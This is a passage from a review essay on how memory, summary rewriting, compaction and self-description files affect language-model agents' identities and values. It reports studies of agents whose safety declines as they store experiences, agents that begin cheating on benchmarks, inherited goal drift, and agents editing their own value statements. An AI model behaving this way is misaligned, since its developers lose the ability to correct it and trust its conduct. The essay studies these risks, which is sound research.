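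These experiments measured skill, not values. A vague lesson about a puzzle leads to wrong answers, but a vague note need not weaken a value the model already learned in training. If Zhang's explanation is right, rewriting would pull each note towards what the model was likely to write anyway, which could be harmless or even steadying for a value from training. An instruction specific to one job, such as "never skip the slow tests here, even for a one-line change", would be more at risk, because it is the kind of unusual detail that summaries drop. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether rewriting affects the two differently.

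### Checking the summary against a log

Rewriting a note can also exaggerate the preference it records. Lam and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a user who likes mildly spicy food. One summary changes this to "likes spicy food", a later one changes it to "loves very spicy food", and the agent then suggests ghost pepper wings. Similarly, a note about accuracy on payroll software could lose its context and become a rule for everything, including quick drafts that nobody will keep.

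Their remedy is to keep an append-only log beside the summary and regularly correct the summary against it. If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, the total after T rewrites could reach T × ε. Correcting the summary every N rewrites keeps the total below about N × ε, plus whatever error the correction leaves behind. On a scale where 0 means no drift, an error of 0.002 per rewrite could add up to 0.4 after 200 rewrites, but correcting every ten rewrites would hold the accumulated part to about 0.02.

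This result assumes that the correction works, which is hard to ensure if another language model has to make it. The log also preserves only what the agent wrote at the time, so if the agent's stated reason was false, correcting the summary to match the log would restore that false reason.

Lam and colleagues also propose rejecting any new note that contradicts a protected set of core facts. They acknowledge that a strict check may block legitimate changes, such as a user's new address. If the protected set included "accuracy comes before speed" and the developer later decided to put speed first, the check would reject a note recording that decision.

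### An agent that didn't recognise its own summary

An agent may also be unable to tell that a rewrite has happened. Long conversations fill the context window, and many agents handle this with compaction, in which a separate program replaces the conversation with a summary. Waites (2026) describes building such a program in *The Agent That Doesn’t Know Itself*. When the context gets too full, the program pauses the agent, has another language model condense the context, puts the result back and lets the agent continue, so the agent takes no part in the rewriting.

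To test the program, Waites set the threshold to zero, so that a single message triggered compaction. Waites then asked the agent whether it had experienced compaction. The agent said it hadn't, and correctly explained what compaction was. It confirmed that its context contained a summary and described it accurately. When Waites asked how the summary had got there, the agent said the system had supplied it at the start of the conversation, as a "briefing or recap".

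To answer correctly, the agent would have needed some record of its context before the summary, but compaction had removed it. Waites compares the question to asking someone whether they experienced being asleep. When a line giving the number of compactions so far was added to the agent's context, the same model with the same prompts answered correctly.

This is a single demonstration, so it can't show how often agents make the mistake. But the cause applies to any rewritten note, because "Works carefully" looks the same in a first draft as in a thirtieth. With a counter, the agent could see that its notes had changed, but it would need an earlier version to find out what was missing.

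Waites's software also lets a user or the agent "pin" a document, so that compaction puts it back word for word. To show why this is needed, Waites gives the example of a user who mentions a gambling problem and then talks about sport for four hours. If the summary keeps the sport and drops the problem, the chatbot may later offer betting tips. Waites regards many such cases as failures of context, not of alignment. On that view, the chatbot could be as disposed as ever to protect vulnerable people and lack only the fact that would have made it hold back. An observer who saw only the betting tips might wrongly conclude that its values had drifted.

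### How the brain and the agent compare

The table sets reconsolidation beside the three designs.

| | Recalled memory in a brain | Append-only log | Summary rewritten in place | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a change? | A reminder, mainly one with a moderate surprise | New events add entries; nothing alters old ones | A new event, a schedule or a full context window | Each answered question, for links; new information, for notes |
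| What changes? | How strong the memory is, and perhaps its content | The length of the log | The wording, and often the meaning | Link weights; a note's content only in a merge |
| Does the original survive? | Unclear: it may be gone or just hard to retrieve | Yes | Only if the software keeps old versions | Yes after retrieval; a merge may replace it |
| Who can inspect it? | Nobody directly; researchers infer changes from behaviour | Anyone with access to the file | Anyone with access, but only the current text unless old versions exist | Anyone with access to the notes and weights |

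People risk changing a memory whenever they recall it, but a developer can prevent changes to an agent's file by making it read-only. A developer can also check whether a memory is lost or just hard to retrieve, which is still an open question in rats. If an agent with REALM stops mentioning its refusal, the developer can open the store and see whether the note is missing or its links are weak.

In-place summarising is more like retelling a story than like reconsolidation. Zhang and colleagues make this comparison, citing Bartlett. But a person who leaves details out of a story may still remember them, as people in the Frankfurt project did when prompted, whereas an agent that has overwritten its only file cannot recover what it left out.

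### Whether stored episodes can make a continuous self

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) describes a 2025 paper on robots in which Incao, Sciutti and Gallagher argue that autobiographical memory and life stories depend on something more basic, a continuous awareness of oneself from moment to moment. They reject the assumption, implied by comparing a brain with a file, that remembering is mainly record-keeping. Someone listening to a tune hears each note as following the last and leading to the next, without having to recall anything. The philosopher Edmund Husserl called this hold on the last note retention and the anticipation of the next protention. According to Incao and colleagues, this continuity comes from moving and sensing one's own body, not from stored episodes, so adding memory to a system that lacks it can't supply it.

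Prescott and Dominey (2024), in *Synthesizing the temporal self*, propose that a young child experiences a persistent self, and that this supports the experience of remembering. If an agent has no such self, it would read "I refused the shortcut" as it would read a first-person entry in a stranger's diary.

Zare accepts most of the objection and treats continuity as having two layers, with autobiographical memory resting on the more basic awareness. Zare thinks current language models lack that awareness, and that an external log doesn't give them autobiographical memory either. To count as autobiographical memory, a log would have to let past events change how the agent evaluates things and what it expects, not just add text to its context. One test is whether an event still affects how the agent acts when no record of it is in view. The accountant might well pass this test because of habit,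 but an agent with frozen weights can't once a new session starts without the note.

The objection doesn't show that an agent's values must be unstable. The working definition for machines depends only on what an agent does, and a stranger's diary can influence what a reader does. Gemma held on to an answer more firmly when the prompt presented that answer as Gemma's own. This result doesn't depend on whether Gemma has a continuous self.

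But the objection does weaken the comparison with a human life story. If the accountant's story is wrong, she still has the habits and feelings that her actual past left in her. Apart from its notes, the agent keeps only the weights it shares with every other copy of the model. Suppose one copy has refused shortcuts and another has taken them, and a developer swaps their memory stores between sessions. Each copy's only record would then be of the other's past. Zare suggests checking whether an agent can distinguish events it caused from events it merely read about. Neither copy could do so after the swap, because each would know of both kinds of event only from text.

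## Whether an agent follows its self-description or its memories

An agent often has two texts about itself, a self-description file and the notes it has built up, and they can conflict. A developer might write "accuracy comes before speed" in the file, while the notes record fifty sessions in which users wanted quick answers. Experiments on which text an agent follows seem to contradict each other, partly because some measured what the agent called itself and others measured what it did.

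### A description that works as an instruction

A person's life story also describes who they are, but revising it doesn't directly change what they do. If the accountant writes in her diary tonight that she is no longer afraid of her manager, she will probably still be nervous tomorrow. An agent's self-description, however, is part of the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before any conversation. In Hermes, an agent program made by Nous Research, SOUL.md comes first in the system prompt and replaces the program's default identity. If the file is empty or fails to load, Hermes uses the default identity.

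Tallam argues that such a file functions "less like aspiration and more like constitution". When people describe themselves differently, their behaviour usually changes later, which gives others time to object or hold them to what they said. An agent's behaviour can change as soon as the software loads the new text. If the agent can edit the file itself, it also helps choose the character that will act in later sessions, though the developer approved only the original.

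The comparison with a constitution has limits. Most constitutions are hard to amend, but an agent can change SOUL.md with one command, and OpenClaw only asks it to tell the user afterwards. The file also doesn't override everything else. Tallam notes that a model's safety training usually outweighs instructions that contradict it. OpenClaw advises users to keep SOUL.md for voice, stance and style, and to put operating rules in a separate file. If they do, an edit to SOUL.md may change how the agent talks without changing its priorities.

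### Restoring the old description

Tallam tested how much an edit to an agent's self-description still affects the agent after someone undoes the edit. The original description told GPT-4.1 mini to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty. The edited one told it to be concise, decisive and action-oriented, with as few caveats as possible. While the edited description was in place, the agent handled repeated messages from a user who wanted fast answers, and it decided whether to store each exchange.

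Tallam then compared four versions of the agent on five tasks with missing information, such as deciding whether to release a barely tested software fix or let an odd-looking payment through. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers from 1 to 7.

| Version of the agent | Decisive style | Bias towards action | Thoroughness | Openness about uncertainty | Fit with current description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
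| Original description, no notes | 2.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no notes | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with notes | 7.0 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, notes kept | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The edit alone raised the score for decisive style from 2.0 to 7.0, so a few sentences in the file did change conduct at once. Restoring the original undid only part of that. Tallam divides the shift that remained by the full shift:

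(5.4 − 2.0) ÷ (7.0 − 2.0) = 3.4 ÷ 5.0 = 0.68

By this measure, 68% of the shift remained. The same calculation gives 65% for bias towards action and 94% for both thoroughness and openness about uncertainty. However, the test used only five tasks, and the judge came from the same family as the model it was judging. The notes made no difference to the decisive style score while the edited description was in place, but that score was already at its maximum.

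### Following a user's wishes

Tallam interprets the result as drift that persisted in memory. But the messages the agent had received were requests, including one from the user to keep in mind that the team cared more about speed than about a complete first answer. An assistant that cared about accuracy as much as ever might still give short, decisive answers to a team that kept asking for them. Similarly, the accountant might send a hurried client a one-page summary without caring less about the figures.

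Tallam's design can't rule this out. The model's weights stayed the same, so once the original description was restored, the agent had only that description and the notes to work from. The edited description could have had a lasting effect only by influencing which exchanges the agent stored or how it worded them. A fifth version of the agent, given the same messages but the original description throughout, would have shown whether it did. If that version had also scored 5.4, the user's requests alone would explain the result.

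Even so, the agent didn't simply do as it was told. The original description told it not to "optimize for speed at the cost of missing material uncertainty", and one of the tasks concerned a possible data breach. If the developer meant that instruction to hold whatever users wanted, the notes outweighed a priority the developer had set, but the agent behaved correctly if the instruction was a default that users could change. The experiment doesn't show whether the developer or the users should have had the final say.

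Models also don't reliably act on what they have stored about a user. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tested 16 memory systems on 1,000 user preferences. Each system had to recall a preference and, separately, do a task where that preference mattered but wasn't mentioned. For example, a user who had told the agent about a pollen allergy might ask for help planning a spring picnic. The best system acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall. GPT-4o mini acted on 16.3% of them with the whole conversation history in its context, and on 54.6% when it used the memory system Mem0.

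The requests in Tallam's experiment were much easier to notice, because the user stated them outright, repeated them and applied them to every answer. Stored text can affect actions as well as wording. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that biased memories in the system prompt changed tool use in every model tested.

Changing the user would help separate the two readings. Suppose the agent kept its notes but began working for a second team that had never asked for speed. If it went back to careful answers, it had been following the first team's wishes. If it gave the second team hasty answers too, that would look more like a change in values, since values apply across situations, but it could also mean the agent had failed to notice whose preference the notes recorded.

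### The follow-up on two more models

Tallam repeated the experiment on GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, using ten tasks and three runs of each. This time the notes were fifty short technical questions and answers, written in advance and unrelated to the tasks, with no preferences in them. Software, rather than a judge model, measured how far each answer was from the control's answer to the same task, both character by character and by meaning. The table gives the average distance in meaning, where 0 is no difference, and the average answer length in characters.

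| Version of the agent | GPT-4o mini: distance | GPT-4o mini: length | Claude Haiku 4.5: distance | Claude Haiku 4.5: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, no notes | 0 | 1,580 | 0 | 1,726 |
| Edited description, no notes | 0.153 | 508 | 0.130 | 1,530 |
| Edited description, with notes | 0.196 | 318 | 0.184 | 818 |
| Original description restored, notes kept | 0.149 | 575 | 0.145 | 1,143 |

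For each task, Tallam divided the distance after the restoration by the distance with the edited description and notes. The ratio averaged 0.78 for GPT-4o mini and 0.80 for Claude, well above the 0.30 threshold Tallam set beforehand.

Tallam warns that this apparent replication may not be one. Almost any change to a model's context can change its wording, and these measures count every difference, including those unrelated to decisiveness. Adding the notes to the edited description also increased the character-level distance only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.83 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.73 to 0.75 for Claude, although the distance in meaning increased more. The ratio will be close to 1 whenever all three altered versions are about equally far from the control, whatever the reason.

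Tallam's caveats understate the problem. The fifty items were fixed in advance, so the edited description couldn't have influenced them. After the restoration, the agent read exactly what it would have read if nobody had edited its description, so none of its distance from the control can be left over from the edit. The distance more likely comes from the effect of fifty short answers on a model's writing. Consistent with this, Claude wrote less with the original description and the notes (1,143 characters) than with the edited description alone (1,530).

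Tallam has planned a larger study of 2,700 answers. One condition replaces the notes with filler text of the same length, which should show whether the content of the notes matters or only their length.

### The agent that stopped being Paul

In February 2026, an agent called Paul replied to an ordinary greeting by referring to Paul as somebody else. It also denied that it could message its user on Discord, the chat service they were using. Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated the cause in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*

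Paul was a persona, an assigned character, running on Claude Opus 4.5. The software activated the agent at intervals for automatic checks called heartbeats. Fraile Navarro first suspected that these repetitive exchanges had gradually displaced the persona, but the agent never lost it in 46 tests with the persona in the system prompt, including a word-for-word replay of the incident.

The fault was in the software, which supplied the persona when a session began but left it out whenever the session resumed. In one test, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second, while all 21 earlier messages stayed in the context. The agent still had Paul's history but no longer had his description in its instructions.

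Fraile Navarro used this fault to vary the description and the history separately.

| Persona in the system prompt | What came before the test message | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On every turn | 1 to 15 heartbeats | 0 of 20 sessions failed |
| On the first turn only | 1 to 15 heartbeats | 37 of 40 failed |
| On the first turn only | A human conversation with plenty about the persona | 0 of 20 treated Paul as someone else |
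| Restored for the test message | Heartbeats without the persona | 10 of 10 recovered |

A session counted as a failure if the agent treated Paul as someone else, didn't recognise that the user was writing on Discord, or replied with the code it was supposed to use only for heartbeats. In 31 of the 40 sessions without the persona, the agent treated Paul as someone else. Even the ten sessions with only one heartbeat all failed.

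The human conversations show that an agent's history can sustain a persona, at least briefly, without the description. It isn't clear what made them protective, because they differed from heartbeats both in who was talking and in how much they revealed about Paul, and Fraile Navarro couldn't separate the effects of these two differences.

An agent could also converse normally without identifying as Paul. When the test message didn't mention Paul by name, none of ten agents without the persona treated Paul as someone else, but all ten identified themselves as Claude when Fraile Navarro asked, "who am I talking to right now?" Contradicting a confused agent, as the real user had done, restored normal conversation in only 13 of 37 cases. Among agents that recovered this way, only 1 of 18 spoke as Paul when asked the same question, compared with all 17 agents that had the persona throughout.

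That last comparison uses categories that Fraile Navarro revised after coders disagreed about replies that mentioned both Paul and the underlying model. The original categories gave a similar result (0 of 18 against 15 of 17). All the sessions used one model and one kind of agent software, so other agents may maintain a persona better or worse.

### Knowing about an identity and speaking from it

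Fraile Navarro distinguishes represented identity from enacted identity. A model represents an identity if its context contains information about it, and enacts the identity if it speaks as that character when it uses the word "I". The agents that lost their persona still represented Paul, because their context contained messages about him, but they answered as Claude.

Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, make a related distinction between an agent having each part of its identity in context at some point and having all the parts there at once. Suppose an agent's identity consists of a name, a role and a rule about privacy. Its context includes only the name at one step, only the role at the next and only the rule at a third. Someone who asked about each part at the right moment would conclude that the agent had kept its identity. But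 the three parts were never in context together, so the agent never made a decision using all of them.

In Perrier and Bennett's notation, ◇p means that p is true at some step within a period. If ◇(p and q) is true, then ◇p and ◇q are both true, but the reverse doesn't follow. They base two scores on this difference. Weak persistence is the share of periods in which every part of the identity appears at some step. Strong persistence is the share in which all the parts appear at the same step, so it can never be higher than weak persistence. In the example, weak persistence is 100% and strong persistence is 0%.

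Tallam uses the same distinction to explain why the restored description didn't bring back the old behaviour. The distinction fits poorly here, because both the description and the notes were in the agent's instructions when it answered. The two texts supported different answers, and the notes had more influence. The distinction fits Paul better, because there the description was missing from the system prompt.

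### Why the two results are compatible

In Fraile Navarro's study, restoring the description made the agent speak as Paul again immediately, but in Tallam's it undid only 32% of GPT-4.1 mini's shift towards decisiveness. The studies used different models, and some models may give the system prompt more weight than others. The studies also differed in what they measured and in what the agent had been asked to do. Fraile Navarro measured whether the agent spoke as Paul and knew how it was communicating, and the agent's history contained no requests to be anyone else, so little in it conflicted with the restored description. Tallam measured how the agent gave advice, and the notes in that study contained direct requests to behave differently from the description.

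The same agent could easily follow its self-description in some ways and its memories in others. Suppose an agent named Paul has a description that calls for careful testing and notes that record a user's repeated requests to hurry. With both loaded, the agent might introduce itself as Paul and then skip the slow tests. Two people would then reach opposite conclusions about whether the description was working if one checked only the agent's name and the other checked only its testing.

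The incident also shows where the comparison with a constitution can fail in practice. The software wasn't passing Paul's file to the model, and opening the file wouldn't have revealed the problem because nobody had changed the text. OpenClaw now supplies the persona on every turn by default, though the old behaviour is still an option.

### Keeping an assigned identity

Models sometimes seem attached to whatever identity they have been given. *The Artificial Self*, a paper on AI identity, reports experiments that gave a model an identity in its system prompt and asked how much it would like to switch to various others. The identities differed in what "I" referred to, such as the model's weights, its character or the current conversation. Models consistently disliked an identity with contradictions in it. The paper's explanation is that a model predicts text by modelling whatever is producing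 it, which is easier when the source is coherent.

A follow-up experiment tested contradictory versions of six identities on five models, collecting 29,400 ratings. Every coherent identity scored higher on average than its contradictory version. But when a model's own system prompt contained a contradictory identity, that identity received the highest average rating in 36 of 48 combinations of assigned identity and alternatives, and the second highest in the other 12.

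GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 accounted for much of this, since they preferred their assigned identity in every combination and often overlooked its contradictions. The more capable models favoured their assigned identity less. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions and sometimes explained them away, for instance by calling them productive.

These preferences resemble Gemma's tendency to stick with answers it could see were its own. They suggest that an assigned description has an advantage while it is in the system prompt, but not that the model will still prefer the description once it is removed. Paul's case suggests that it may not, since the persona ended after one heartbeat without the description.

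The ratings also have little to do with values. The identities differed mainly in what the model was supposed to be, and no model had to give anything up to keep an identity. An agent could put accuracy before speed whether it thought of itself as a set of weights or as a single conversation.

### From descriptions to values

Agents can write about both their names and their values. *MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) placed 25 agents, all running Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert where they died if they ran out of water. Each agent had a fixed original profile and a current one that it could revise after reflecting on its memories. Both profiles listed its values and moral boundaries. Over nine runs, the agents added 111 boundaries, 27 of them about self-deception. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy."

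Ng and colleagues warn that such an edit doesn't show that an agent's values or actions have changed. The simulation didn't enforce the boundaries, so an agent could add one and break it on its next turn. The software also showed each agent its old and current profiles and asked whether it had changed, which may have prompted it to write about moral growth. An agent that starts out ruthless and later adds a rule against harming others might be learning from experience, or its training might be affecting how it plays the role.

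Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, came closer to testing a value, because they measured what agents chose under pressure. They gave three models a description of an assistant that treats rules as non-negotiable, along with three memories of resisting pressure. In one memory, which is very close to the shortcut note, a manager wanted to skip a verification step and the agent declined. The models then faced workplace dilemmas from 12 regulated fields, chose one of several options and received a message challenging their choice.

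With the description and memories, Gemma 4 followed the rules in 97.1% of runs, 5.8 percentage points more than without them, which cut its violations by about two-thirds. The same text made no reliable difference to GLM-5.3-Flash (0.2 points lower) or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (1.2 points higher). All three models expressed a strong commitment to the rules in every run, with or without the added text, so asking them what they valued would not have revealed these differences.

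Kang and colleagues also tried adding a paragraph telling the agent that its infrastructure had changed but its values had not, and that it should return to its documented identity if it noticed any drift. The paragraph had no reliable effect on any of the models.

The study always gave the models the description and the memories together, so it can't show which of them helped Gemma. There was also little room for improvement, since the prompts already included the rules and all three models followed them more than 90% of the time without any added text. But Gemma's result shows that a description and a few remembered refusals can change how often a model gives in. GLM and DeepSeek followed the rules about as often without those memories, so the refusals seem to have described what these two models would have done anyway.

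## Whether values change in agents with long histories

Gemma was given ready-made memories of refusals, three at a time, which helped it follow workplace rules. An agent that works for months builds up its own memories and draws conclusions from them that its developers may not have checked. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Herd (2025) argued that this could change the agent's alignment, meaning how well its aims fit what its developers intended.

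### How memories could change an agent's aims

Herd begins by arguing that a new belief can change people's conduct a great deal, because they follow their values according to how they think the world works. A child who finds out that meat comes from killing animals may become a vegetarian, though she cared about animals all along. Herd gives the example of an AI trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people. It concludes that some animals or AI systems count as people, and stores that conclusion. In later sessions it still tries not to harm people, but it applies the rule to many more beings.

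By the definitions used so far, this agent has changed a belief but kept its value. Herd is concerned with the effect on conduct, which can be as large as if the value had changed. The distinction still matters for repair, because a developer who finds the stored belief can delete it.

Herd also expected that memory could eventually fix an agent's values, which Herd called "value crystallization". A newly trained model has many loosely defined goals that sometimes conflict. Suppose the agent with the slow tests thinks about one such conflict, concludes that accuracy comes first and stores the conclusion. Next time it starts from that conclusion and decides new cases to fit it. It might eventually reach what researchers call reflective stability, where thinking about its goals no longer leads it to change them. Herd thought this could be good or bad for alignment, and that the result might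 depend heavily on the path the agent took. For example, a copy of the agent that met an impatient client first might conclude that speed matters most.

In April 2025, Herd knew of no agent with the kind of long-term memory this would require, but such agents now exist. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* reproduces instructions for an agent to record "thoughts, decisions, opinions, lessons learned" and to keep the essence instead of raw logs. An agent that follows these instructions will regularly write down its own opinions for later sessions.

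### Whether training wins in the end

But an agent with frozen weights starts every session with the dispositions its training gave it. If a carefully trained agent once stored the note "slow tests are a waste of time", it may doubt, ignore or reword that note when it next reads it. On this view, memories can shift an agent for a while, but its training keeps returning it to its original dispositions.

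Such a pull limits drift but may not prevent it. Suppose an agent's trained position on some value is 0, its experiences push its notes 1 point away each session, and each rewriting removes a fixed share of the distance. The notes settle where the pull equals the push, at a distance equal to the push divided by that share. If rewriting removes half the distance, they settle 2 points away, and if it removes a tenth, they settle 10 points away. The objection therefore depends on how strong the pull is, and an append-only log has no such pull because its entries are never rewritten. In Tallam's experiment, restoring an agent's original description did not restore its conduct while its notes remained.

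Herd accepts part of the objection. A commenter called plex predicted that most current alignment work would fail with future systems, for the reasons Herd gave. Herd replied that a learning agent is still built around a language model, so aligning that model remains important, but that this probably leaves a gap. The example about people shows where the gap could be. Even if training made the agent want to avoid harming people in every session, it would still act on its stored idea of who counts as a person.

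Herd offered only anecdotes about value change in existing chatbots and called for experiments. Researchers have since run many, but they measured different things.

### A user's preferences in the wrong place

An agent's notes about its user can affect how it does tasks unrelated to those notes. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* describes 105 invented scenarios in which an agent has to choose settings for a professional tool. In one, the agent has to merge a large product catalogue for a user who likes to skim novels. It should check the data thoroughly, but the memory may lead it to choose a "quick" check.

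The researchers compared the settings each model chose with and without memories, and measured the share of important settings that were worse with memories. In eight models, this share was 38% to 83% with memories of traits such as impatience or thrift. It was only 5% to 12% with neutral memories of similar length and detail, so the content of the memories caused most of the change.

These rates describe a worst case, because a language model wrote the scenarios and revised them over several attempts to make GPT-5.2 err as badly as possible. Some memories also shared words with the tool settings. When the researchers swapped in memories from other scenarios that shared no words with the settings, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4.

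The experiment measured how models apply a user's preferences, not what the models value. Inside Llama 3.3, the memories shifted activity in the same direction as explicit instructions to behave that way, such as a request for haste. In the main test, the researchers put the memories straight into the instructions, so the agents didn't rewrite anything. In a second test, three memory programs selected what to store from conversations. They often dropped the personal context, so a habit of skimming novels could become a general preference for speed. The models still chose worse settings in this test.

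*Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested what happens when assistants write such notes themselves. Five models each had a chat about a topic such as organising a garage, in which the user made a passing remark, and then wrote a memory of the chat. The notes mentioned anxiety, numbers or forms in 78% to 100% of cases, compared with 0% to 5% when the user hadn't made the remark. The models then answered an unrelated question. Only DeepSeek left out important information clearly more often than after the same chat without the remark, by 8 percentage points. For Gemini, a chat without the remark had already raised the rate of missing information from 16% to 27%. The models readily recorded passing remarks as lasting traits, but a stored trait didn't always change their later answers.

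### Assigned values in a simulated society

Other researchers give models values to act out. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, created about 1,200 characters from real answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Each character had a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from "survival" (emphasizing economic and physical security) to "self-expression" (emphasizing personal freedom and quality of life). The characters talked in pairs, about six conversations each, on topics such as farm prices and the retirement age. Another model judged the values they expressed.

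| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters who clearly expressed their assigned values at the start | 44.2% | 44.6% | 32.1% |
| Characters whose values drifted afterwards | 1.9% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Traditional and survival-oriented characters, as assigned | 10.3% | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| Traditional and survival-oriented characters, at the end | 18.4% | 37.2% | 39.2% |

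Hardly any characters drifted, yet the share of traditional, survival-oriented characters nearly doubled with GPT-4o and almost quadrupled with Gemma. Both results can be true because Atif and colleagues used different baselines. They measured each character's drift from the values it expressed in its first two conversations, but they measured the group's shift from the values they had assigned. Suppose they assign survival values to 10 of 100 characters, 30 others express survival values in their first two conversations, and 2 more start doing so later. Only 2% have drifted, but the share with survival values has risen from 10% to 42%.

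The drift figures are probably also too low, because Atif and colleagues compared each character's first two conversations with its whole history, which includes those two. With six conversations, the first two make up a third of that history.

Atif and colleagues think that assigned personas are too weak to override tendencies from training, which would support the objection to Herd. But when they removed age, religion, job and similar details from 82 characters and kept the assigned values, GPT-4o expressed those values 71% of the time. So the models could often follow a value description when it didn't compete with other details. The topics may also have contributed to the shift, since a discussion of unemployment benefits is likely to include arguments about security whatever the speakers' values are.

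This study measured the values of assigned characters. After each conversation, the software added a summary to the character's memory, including the conversation's estimated effect on the character's values. It didn't rewrite earlier summaries, so the study doesn't show whether drift would stay low if it did.

### Manners and tastes in long coding sessions

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used 57 real sessions in which people worked with coding agents, some with more than 2,000 user messages. At various points they copied the session, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was, and then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect later work. A model in a fresh chat might say that it has no preferences, but after hours of coding it might say "Python".

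Ding and colleagues used a judge model to score each answer from 0 to 3 for how well it kept the usual assistant manner. They measured drift by subtracting a model's score after a long session from its score after meaningless filler text of the same length. When 23 models each continued from the same session, 17 had a difference of at least 0.30. Across all 57 sessions, the difference averaged only 0.165 for Claude Sonnet 5, and judge models from five families gave conflicting results on whether there was any drift on average. Their results were more consistent on which models changed more than others. In a later test, the difference was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and near zero for GPT-6.

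The change was already present a tenth of the way through a session and declined slightly afterwards. Shuffled sessions and sessions about unrelated work had similar effects, so the model was apparently reacting to having real coding work in its context, rather than having its values slowly changed by a particular history.

These sessions also included 169 compactions. The average change in drift across them was −0.03, so condensing the history neither restored the assistant manner nor weakened it further. This is evidence about how rewriting affects manner and expressed tastes, but not other traits. A model that starts naming Python as its favourite language may still be just as unwilling to skip a test.

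Ding and colleagues could restore the model's usual manner with a short reminder, but the reminder included the claim that the model had no aesthetic preferences. Models scored higher for disclaiming preferences, so the improvement partly shows that they follow instructions.

Compaction can remove rules that affect an agent's conduct. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 constraints that users stated in 44 coding sessions and found that about 81% survived compaction. Rules about how to work and what not to do disappeared about six times as often as specifications of what to build. This makes sense because an agent can often recover a specification from the program, but can't tell from the program that the user forbade skipping the slow tests. In separate benchmark runs, however, agents began to cheat before the first compaction, so losing the rules can't explain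 why they started.

### When an agent's own opinions and refusals change

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a history changes a model's own views. They asked models for their positions, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked again. They also had models choose between actions that implied a position. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions and 40.6% of its actions. After reading political texts, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated positions and 23.3% of its actions.

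These are large changes, but many of the questions were close. Geng and colleagues chose safety questions on which one model had complied and another refused, and in the debates each model faced an opponent trying to change its mind. The discussion also stayed in the context throughout, so the changes didn't require rewriting a memory. Stated positions and actions didn't always change together. In the debates, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9% of its stated positions but 40.0% of its actions.

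Refusing harmful requests is closer to a trained value, because developers deliberately train models to do it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), models sometimes behaved unsafely when they had a store of past successes and failures, but none did without memory. One agent stayed safe for dozens of rounds, then suddenly became much less safe at round 60. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports a similar decline in agents whose stored experiences all came from harmless tasks, such as simulated household chores. Tests every 20 steps showed that attacks succeeded more often soon after the agents began storing experiences, and no model returned to its original level of safety. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline.

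This is the best evidence here against the idea that training always pulls an agent back to its trained values. It doesn't show that the agents stopped caring about harm, in whatever sense they did before, because a memory full of completed tasks may simply encourage a model to treat the next request as another task to complete. The agents were also accumulating experiences, and the experiments didn't isolate the effect of rewriting old ones.

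An agent can also pick up a changed priority from a history it didn't produce. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that all the agents tested in a simulated stock market strayed to some extent from an assigned goal, often by failing to sell shares that no longer fitted it. According to *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), newer agents mostly keep such a goal under pressure. But when researchers gave them the history of a weaker agent that had already strayed, the newer agents often continued in the same direction. A developer who installs a better model but keeps the old notes might keep the old model's drift. These experiments tested an assigned goal, making a profit for a fictional fund, and didn't test the effect of rewriting memory.

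### When an agent can edit its values

A direct test would let some agents rewrite their notes, prevent others from doing so, and measure what each would give up for a particular value. None of these experiments did all of this, but three approximated parts of it.

*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) compared ways for users to correct an agent that had agreed with a claim and stored it. Without a correction, the agent program Hermes failed in 36.3% of later conversations on the same subject. The rate fell to 33.6% when the user took the claim back in conversation, and to 30.3% when the stored notes were edited, about the same as when nothing carried over from the earlier session (30.0%). Results for OpenClaw were similar. The notes affected later conduct, and editing them removed most of their effect, but most failures had other causes. The study measured a habit of agreeing with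 users, which is only loosely related to what an agent values.

In the desert simulation, Ng and colleagues varied how much an agent had to remember before it could reflect on its memories and revise its profile. Of 25 agents, 5 revised their profiles at the lowest threshold, 2 at the middle one and 1 at the highest. More reflection led to more rewriting, as expected, but eight revisions are too few to show whether the agents' self-descriptions were changing in any particular direction.

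Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, came closest. They gave Claude Opus 5 a short statement of values based on one of Schwartz's four groups and had it improve a program over 15 sessions. The openness statement told it to prefer bold changes, and the conservation statement told it to reuse proven methods. The statements clearly affected the agents' choices. On one contest problem, all the agents with the openness statement used flexible search methods, while all those with the conservation statement kept a simpler, column-based approach.

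In most runs, the software restored the original statement before every session. In a follow-up on the contest problem, the agent could edit its statement and keep the changes for later sessions. The table shows the average final scores of ten runs.

| Original statement | Agent couldn't edit it | Agent could edit it |
|---|---|---|
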